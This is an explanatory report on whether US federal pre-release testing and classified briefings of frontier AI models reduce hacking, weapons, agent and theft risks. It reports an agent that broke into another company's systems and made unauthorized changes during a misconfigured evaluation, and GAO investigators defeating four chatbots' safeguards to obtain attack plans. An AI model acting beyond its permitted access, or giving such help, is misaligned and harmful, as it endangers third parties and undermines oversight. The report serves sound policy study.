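# Can federal safety testing or classified briefings reduce the threats from frontier AI?

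## What testing, briefing and threat reduction mean here

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The United States government tests some frontier models before their developers release them. A small centre in the Commerce Department does part of this work. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. Another part of the work is secret. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified measure of how well AI models can hack. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies through computer networks and defends them, decides which models cross the threshold. Officials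 and lawmakers also receive classified briefings, which are closed presentations to people cleared to hear classified information, who may not repeat it.

People disagree about whether any of this makes an attack or an accident less likely or less harmful. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) makes the supporters' case that the government gets an "early look" at certain powerful models and so becomes more aware of the risks. Critics mostly accept the early access but object to the secrecy around it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish its rules for examining models. A Semafor columnist pointed out that nobody approves medicines or checks car safety by secret methods, but suspected that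 the government had little to hide yet. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, saw good reasons to classify the benchmark itself but none to hide how the programme works. Advocacy groups asked for the rules in an open letter, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

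Most of that argument is about trust and accountability. It has little bearing on whether testing reduces the threats, since a secret test could in principle prevent an attack and a published one could go unread. The supporters' case is also incomplete, because making an official more aware of a danger does not by itself reduce it.

### The four threats

AI-assisted hacking is the threat that changed White House policy. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed the change to a new class of models that find security flaws very quickly. One of them was Mythos, which its developer, Anthropic, withheld from the public over safety concerns. Defenders can use the same skill to find the flaws first, so restricting a model to prevent hacking can hinder them as well as attackers.

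Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is an older worry, already listed in Office of Sen. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an earlier Senate proposal for federal oversight. The fear is that a model could guide an unskilled person through work that used to need an expert. Some recent public evidence concerns cruder attacks. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. As CBS News reported in *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), investigators got plans for attacks with explosives or on the electrical grid from all four, each in under 12 hours. The details were not novel, and many were already on the internet, but the models cut the time needed from weeks or months to hours. To get the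 plans, the investigators had to defeat the models' safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO ran too few trials for statistical significance and that its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. The tests therefore show that safeguards can fail, but not how often, and they did not cover weapons of mass destruction.

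An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software, and it can act outside its instructions even without a malicious user. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) relayed a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation that the outside firm Irregular had misconfigured. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes. Meta was the third major developer to disclose a similar incident, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

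The last threat is theft of the models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) cited a five-step security scale from the research organisation RAND. He judged in September 2024 that no developer met the third step, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or a disloyal employee. That judgement may well be out of date.

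Not all lawmakers work from this list. Every US bill compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over AI. Executive Order 14409 names theft as a concern, but its classified benchmark measures only hacking ability. The choice of which threat to test for matters because even a perfect hacking benchmark would not measure whether a developer secures its own servers.

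People also don't always mean the same size of harm. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A programme might do much to reduce hospital ransomware but very little to reduce the risk of events on that scale, or the reverse.

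### Four practices that people run together

Testing a model means giving someone access to it and having them try to draw out the most it can do. Testers call this elicitation, and it produces a finding about the model's capabilities. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), joining Anthropic and OpenAI, whose arrangements date from 2024.

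A briefing informs officials. It may report test results, but it may instead describe a foreign hacking group or a model that no American agency has tested.

Sharing threat information serves a different audience, the people who run the systems under attack. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and get patches distributed. A rural hospital's network manager, for example, needs the patch and someone to install it, not an assessment of which model found the flaw.

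Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. Belfield called this "release gate regulation". Regulators would review independent tests and, if unsatisfied, could require more tests or stronger protections before authorizing deployment. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out reading the order's testing provisions as authority for any such requirement. The government still has other ways to intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

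Federal AI testing is voluntary and carries no power of refusal, so it is not much like drug approval or car safety regulation, two popular comparisons. Approval of a medicine is a licence. For car safety, federal researchers crash the cars, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards, as the Associated Press described in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Any success of drug approval or crash testing therefore can't simply be credited to the present AI programme. Some proposals would move the programme closer to those arrangements. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, proposes publishing hazard levels for AI and stationing federal examiners inside the leading developers, much as bank supervisors work now.

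### How classification works

Classified information is information whose disclosure the government restricts by law. Presidents have mostly set the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which Obama issued in 2009, has three levels based on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only designated officials may make the original decision to classify, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control, and it must fit one of the order's listed subjects. Two of these plainly bear on AI tests: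 the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that relate to national security, and weapons of mass destruction.

To see classified material, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". A clearance alone is not enough, so a cleared engineer who works on submarines has no right to see a report on AI hacking. Nobody may take the material off official premises without authorization, and agencies must control how people use, store, copy and send it, so in practice people read and discuss it in secure rooms. Someone who learns there that a particular water utility is vulnerable cannot then call the utility to warn it.

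In an emergency, an agency head may authorize disclosure of classified information to uncleared people to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but must disclose as little as possible. Whenever practicable, officials should also put the classified part of a mostly unclassified document in an annex, or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. Nobody may classify information to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials therefore have discretion, within limits, over a good part of the secrecy around any one test.

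Nuclear-weapons information falls under separate rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* describes the category as "all information concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of such material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition is based on subject, regardless of who wrote the information, so a weapon calculation from a private company's chatbot could qualify. This is one reason serious nuclear tests of a model need testers with security clearances.

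### The five conditions

A federal test or classified briefing reduces harm only if someone gets access in time, detects a threat and reports it to a person who can act, and that person then acts and causes less harm to occur than otherwise would have. If any of these conditions fails completely, the test or briefing prevents no harm in that case.

*Timely access* means, for a test, that the testers get the model while there is still time to act on what they find. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways testing could fall short under the present order: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. Joe O'Brien raised a fourth in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Developers run their most capable models internally,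 often long before release, and never release some of them. A test scheduled around a release would come too late for an agent that misbehaves inside the developer's network. A briefing is timely if it takes place before the decision it could affect. If its purpose is to stop the release of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, it is too late once the model is available for download. It could still be in time to help the people who patch systems.

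*Detection* means that the tester finds a real danger. A clean result can mean that the model is harmless or that the attempt at elicitation was weak, and an outside observer can't tell which. Theo Bearman, also in Rosen and O'Brien, noted that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that developers gave them. A briefing relies on tests or intelligence to detect dangers, so it repeats any errors in those sources, and the listener may also misunderstand it.

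*Delivery* looks easier for briefings than for tests because an official is there to receive the information. But that official may have no authority over the problem, and the person who could fix it, perhaps an engineer at the developer or the manager of a power company, may have no clearance. The developer is the natural recipient of test results, and Executive Order 14409 provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves wide discretion.

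*Action* after a test could mean delaying the release, strengthening safeguards, limiting the model to fewer customers or guarding its weights better. If no licence is required, the developer mostly decides what to do. Bearman wanted the voluntary framework to include clear expectations for what companies do with findings before they pass a model on. After a briefing, an official might fund repairs to government networks, draft a bill or privately press a company to act.

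People most often skip the condition that a test or briefing lead to *less harm than would otherwise have occurred*. Without the federal test or briefing, the developer's own testers might have caught the same flaw. An attacker who cannot use one model may turn to another, or to a search engine. GAO's finding that much of the detail was already online supports this point, though the time a model saves still matters. Defensive action can also fail to reduce harm. Jam Kraprayoon, another contributor to Rosen and O'Brien, warned that giving a powerful model to a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team won't by itself make the hospital more secure.

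Briefings often just report test results. When they do, adding the estimated benefit of briefings to the estimated benefit of testing counts the same prevented harm twice.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow illustrate how the conditions combine. They are not estimates of how well the actual programme works.

Take all the harm one would expect from frontier models over some period, each possible event weighted by its probability. Suppose that testers get timely access with probability 0.9. Given access, they detect a real danger with probability 0.6. Given detection, the finding reaches someone able to act with probability 0.9, and given delivery, that person acts with probability 0.5. When all four hold, suppose that 40% of the harm is averted. Then the share of expected harm removed is

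0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.097,

or about 10%. Every number in the chain is at least respectable and the result is still modest. Because each probability is conditional on the steps before it, the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent.

The weakest value is the 40%. Doubling it to 80% doubles the result, to about 19%. Raising the chance of action from 50% to 100% has the same effect. Raising access from 90% to 100% increases the result by only about a ninth, to just under 11%. An agency that negotiates hard for access to the last few models, while nobody acts on half of its findings, is probably working on the wrong problem. If the chance of action could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the result ranges from about 4% to about 16%, which is wide enough to change one's opinion of the programme.

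The probabilities, including access, have to be weighted by harm, and a count of models is a poor substitute. If developers submit nine models out of ten but the tenth carries half of the expected harm, access is 0.5, and the 10% falls to about 5%.

The calculation also leaves things out, some of which favour testing. A developer who expects a federal test may fix a problem beforehand. The testers then find nothing, and the calculation counts no benefit, although this deterrence might be a large part of what testing achieves. Testers also learn, so a method that fails on this year's model may work on the next. A calculation covering a single period misses that improvement.

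The example also omits ways a programme could add to the threat. The Muse Spark break-in happened during a safety evaluation, so tests can cause the harm they look for. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems creates a target for malicious actors. Delaying a model's release can keep it from defenders as well as attackers. If these effects added harm equal to 3% of the original total, the net reduction in the example would be about 7%. A programme with weaker links than those in the example could plausibly do more harm than good.

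## How the United States tests frontier models today

The federal government tests frontier models under two arrangements. The older one is a set of voluntary agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's testing centre, which examines several national-security risks. The newer one, created by Executive Order 14409, is led by the NSA and covers only hacking. The government has not publicly explained how the two relate to each other, and some of the rules are in a framework that the White House is keeping private. Separately, six companies promised in September 2026 to hire their own outside auditors.

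### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. NIST obtained access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests or include the other frontier developers.

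President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 then assigned the classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA. It gave the Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, the classified tests of whether a model could help someone build one. The centre at NIST kept the unclassified tests and continued to deal with companies. This division suited the secrecy rules, because much of what a nuclear tester needs to ask about is Restricted Data, and the Energy Department already employs people cleared to handle it.

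The second Trump administration kept the centre but removed "safety" from its name in 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a pivot away from safety. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in federal policy from safety, such as making a model's behaviour agree with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack. Testing changed less than the new name suggests. The centre renegotiated its existing partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy programme, and later signed more.

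Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists evaluation before public release, assessment afterwards and joint research. The centre also became the companies' main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to fix what testers find.

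NIST said at the same time that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The total probably also includes assessments made after release. NIST did not say how many models the centre had evaluated, so the total may include several evaluations of the same model. It is decent evidence that developers grant access, but it doesn't show whether the testers detected a danger or whether anyone acted on it.

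Some of the centre's work needs no agreement. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that before the May announcement the centre had examined DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and concluded that it underperformed on accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

### What the testers receive

If the public version of a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. Developers therefore often give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, NIST said. Testing these versions shows roughly what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing its filters, or by stealing its weights and removing the refusals.

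However, a stripped version can't show how well the safeguards work. To test that, testers need the version customers will get, and they have to try to break its safeguards, as GAO's investigators did. NIST said that developers "frequently" supply stripped versions, which implies that they sometimes don't, but it didn't say why.

Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models will be tested in such settings, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" it. The number of evaluations that have been classified is not public.

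Besides handing over a model, developers participating in the executive order's framework could face more probing questions about the model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), according to the Congressional Research Service. The answers could considerably help a tester who has 30 days or less, but they are also commercial secrets that companies would rather not have the government keep on file.

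### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave a group of departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers to show the government the models that pass a threshold.

Three officials are responsible for the benchmark: the Treasury secretary; the secretary of war, acting through the director of the NSA; and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They must consult several others, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The Commerce Department, which has almost two years of experience testing frontier models, therefore has an advisory role, and the text the White House issued does not mention CAISI. Press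 accounts tend to blur this distinction; Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*, for example, listed NIST with the NSA and CISA as a builder of the benchmark.

The NSA director then makes the determination, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, War Department officials. Read strictly, the sentence giving the director this role is about where the threshold lies. But someone must also apply the threshold to particular models, and the usual reading gives the NSA director that decision too.

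A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", the organisations that may use the model before its general release. Much of the coverage gets this wrong; Forlini, for instance, counted the 30 days back from public release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March, the government can get access on 30 January at the earliest. The public might not get the model until well after 1 March, because the order doesn't set how long the partners' stage lasts. Testers could therefore have more than 30 days to get a problem fixed before public release.

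They could also have much less time to look for it. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that opened its model for three days would still comply. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Access also comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the developer, but they are also relevant to the threat of theft, since each extra place where an unreleased model runs is another place it could be stolen from.

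Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated purpose for this is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It contains no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no rule for settling disagreements. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models.

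This practice began before the order. In April Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos to selected partners so that they could harden their defences first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By late June the government had a larger role in choosing partners. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved the partners one by one. If that is right, officials had something close to a veto over OpenAI's first customers a month before the framework existed.

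Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, does not rule out all government interference, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce Department used in June to make Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quoted by 高, called the result a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national-security risk. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) put it more mildly, saying that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

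On either account, access to American models may be more dependable than the word "voluntary" implies. But the pressure works only on companies with something to lose in Washington, and the same source said that China doesn't care about that. The bargain is also one-sided, which might put some developers off. The order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company that disputes the designation of its model has no remedy under it.

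The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, which is its most important limit for judging the programme. A model that could coach an amateur through making a pathogen but wrote mediocre exploits would not become a covered frontier model, so neither the government's 30-day window nor the trusted-partner stage would apply to it. The benchmark also measures what a model can do when someone directs it to hack, not whether an agent will break into a system without being told to.

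Any federal test of those other dangers has to take place under the centre's agreements. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists misuse for chemical or biological weapons among the subjects the centre studies. Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which mentions theft of models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the NSA and others to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI, and this help could include joint testing.

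The same memorandum directs national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA therefore tests models that it may also want to use, possibly for breaking into foreign networks. This double role doesn't make its tests wrong, and the agency's hacking experience should help it recognise a model that can hack. But a developer has to trust that the NSA will use a model submitted for testing only for that purpose, and the order leaves the terms of use to be negotiated.

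### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with the industry at the White House the next day. Forlini's unnamed sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said only companies that take part will get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

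The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to tportal's Croatian-language report *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*.

Almost everything publicly known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Several told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports a similar account from a person familiar with the briefing. The framework excludes open models and, according to Axios, explicitly states that it does not restrict them after release. Companies can choose to submit closed models, which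 the government reviews under security terms that both sides agree on.

The exclusion of open models is the best supported of these details. Axios attributed it to more than one person, and 高 cited two people with knowledge of the meeting, though these may be the same people Axios spoke to. But the Daily Signal reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

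The reported definition is harder to reconcile with the order, which covers a model if it passes a threshold on a classified hacking benchmark. The reported wording has no threshold and refers to national-security risk in general. Perhaps the classified benchmark supplies the precision that the framework lacks, but a developer without access to it would still have to guess whether its next model was covered, or ask. In September, people who spoke to Axios still could not say how a company was supposed to approach the government or who would review its model. One of them said the official definition amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

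Accounts also differ on how much the companies had seen beforehand. On the day of the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, citing people familiar with the plans. According to tportal's summary of Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Both accounts could be true if the companies commented on an early version but had not seen the final one.

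Semafor also said that the framework was likely to mirror evaluations already under way. According to Forlini, the government had worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. If that expectation was right, the framework mostly formalized existing practice and would have little effect on the threats.

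Responsibility for running the evaluations was unsettled through August. The White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the lead with the Treasury and commerce secretaries, according to 高. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA sought access to every model, though its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

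### A small centre without a permanent head

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If its budget was constant, the centre received about $17.5 million in the 21 months from the first agreements to May 2026. That is less than $440,000 for each of 40 evaluations, even if it spent the money on nothing else. Other agencies lend evaluators, so its actual resources are somewhat larger. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

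The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One took the job in April 2026 and lost it within days. The next, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director in August while still running the parent institute. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

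Control of the centre seems to be moving towards the White House. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

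Some critics fear that the administration will now alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. More direct access to the White House should help with delivery and action, because Cairncross and Kratsios can press a company or an agency in ways that a NIST scientist cannot. But detection would suffer if staff began to anticipate which findings their new superiors wanted. The public record so far has no example of either effect.

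### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton had taken over the intelligence agencies only in August and was previously a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

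Trump's announcement set no timeline and did not specify the group's authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Reuters, relayed in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), reported that the group has 120 days to examine risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role. Counting from the announcement, the report would be due around the start of February 2027. The group is also supposed to review how AI-related breaches and other incidents are reported, and whether agencies could respond better with their existing powers.

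Clayton has cited finance as a precedent because its regulators, including the Federal Reserve and his own former commission, developed their risk models jointly with the industry. A similar approach to AI might eventually lead to something like a common testing standard. So far, accounts of the announcement don't describe any role for the Force in testing models. Three people were in charge of federal testing in August, and the Force could either settle who is in charge or add another person to the group.

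### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September, five days before the Force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

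On paper, this reaches further than the executive order because it covers biological and chemical risks and applies during training, before any release is planned. However, an outside auditor, unlike a federal tester, assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not necessarily how dangerous the model is. A company can have good controls around a model whose abilities no one has fully uncovered.

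The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so each company chooses its own. Evaluation firms that already work for the developers are in a weak position, since the companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could reduce differences in how thorough the audits are. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if companies have internal teams and hired evaluators. One answer is testing that draws on classified intelligence about foreign hackers or on nuclear-weapons data, which a company's auditor is unlikely to have.

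The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats it as a turn towards lighter regulation after the June order. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

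The companies have until the end of December to hire an auditor, but the White House did not announce a date for the first auditor's report. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies do. Missing the deadline would not be illegal, though it would break a company's promise to the president.

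## What classified knowledge adds to a test

The argument for classified testing is that some dangerous knowledge is secret, so only people with access to it can tell whether a model's answer is right or merely sounds right. A company's hired auditor is unlikely to have that access. If those who have it can turn their judgement into a safeguard without revealing the secret, a classified test can protect the public in a way that an open test can't.

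The argument can fail at any step. If the dangerous knowledge is already in textbooks, a university expert can grade the answers. If the people with clearances can't pass on anything useful, the government learns something but the model doesn't change. The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the law makes it very hard for a company to grade the answers itself.

### Why companies can't grade nuclear answers

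Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear-weapons information, is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has decided to classify it. Anyone who passes it on to injure the United States or help a foreign nation commits a crime, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025).

Using only public sources may not be a defence. In 1979 the Energy Department sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it publishing Howard Morland's article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. Morland had worked from interviews and public material. The government accepted that the science was public but argued that the danger lay in concepts nobody had disclosed together before, and the judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson infer that a model which assembles public facts into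 bomb instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data. They are arguing by analogy from a ruling that doesn't bind other courts, but a company's lawyers would probably take the argument seriously.

Suppose a company asks its model about a step in building a weapon and gets a confident reply. To grade the reply, the company needs the correct answer, which may be Restricted Data, and a grader cleared to see it. If the reply is right, the company may now be storing Restricted Data on its servers. If the company hires physicists to work out an answer key, the key may also be Restricted Data.

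In early 2025, OpenAI tested whether deep research, a model that browses the internet and writes long reports, could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. It used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a harder set on expert knowledge, all unclassified. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help, but wrote that doing without classified information "limits our ability to assess certain steps" and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, lists biological, chemical and hacking abilities among those the company measures for every covered release. It lists nuclear weapons only as a subject for further research, where the planned response to a dangerous model is to consult the government.

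### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic took its models for testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that is responsible for nuclear weapons and holds secrets about them. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in a top secret environment.

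After a year of this, NNSA and Anthropic began work on a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It flags conversations with Claude that seem to be about developing a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its introduction that August.

According to Anthropic, NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they built the classifier from it. NNSA could not share secrets to test the classifier, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It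 ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the results against the expected labels, and Anthropic made adjustments and repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were right. It missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) concerned weapons. If the set had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. No false alarms in 80 is a good result, but compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Anthropic also didn't say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from the ones it had used to improve the classifier.

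A low false-alarm rate matters because almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear matters is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to get weapons help, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise roughly a hundred false alarms for every real attempt it caught.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it falsely flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a useful blind test, though the prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic did not report catching a would-be bomb maker, but such people must be very rare, so the lack of a catch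 is weak evidence about how well the classifier works.

The classifier is the best public evidence that people with secret knowledge can use it to build a safeguard without disclosing it, but it is weaker evidence that the secrets were necessary. A retired diplomat or an academic who studies proliferation might have written a similar list of indicators from open literature, and nobody has published a comparison. Judging whether an answer is correct is harder than recognising a suspicious question, and it is the task that really requires secrets. NNSA's red-teamers presumably did some of that, but Anthropic's announcement includes no findings about how much Claude knew.

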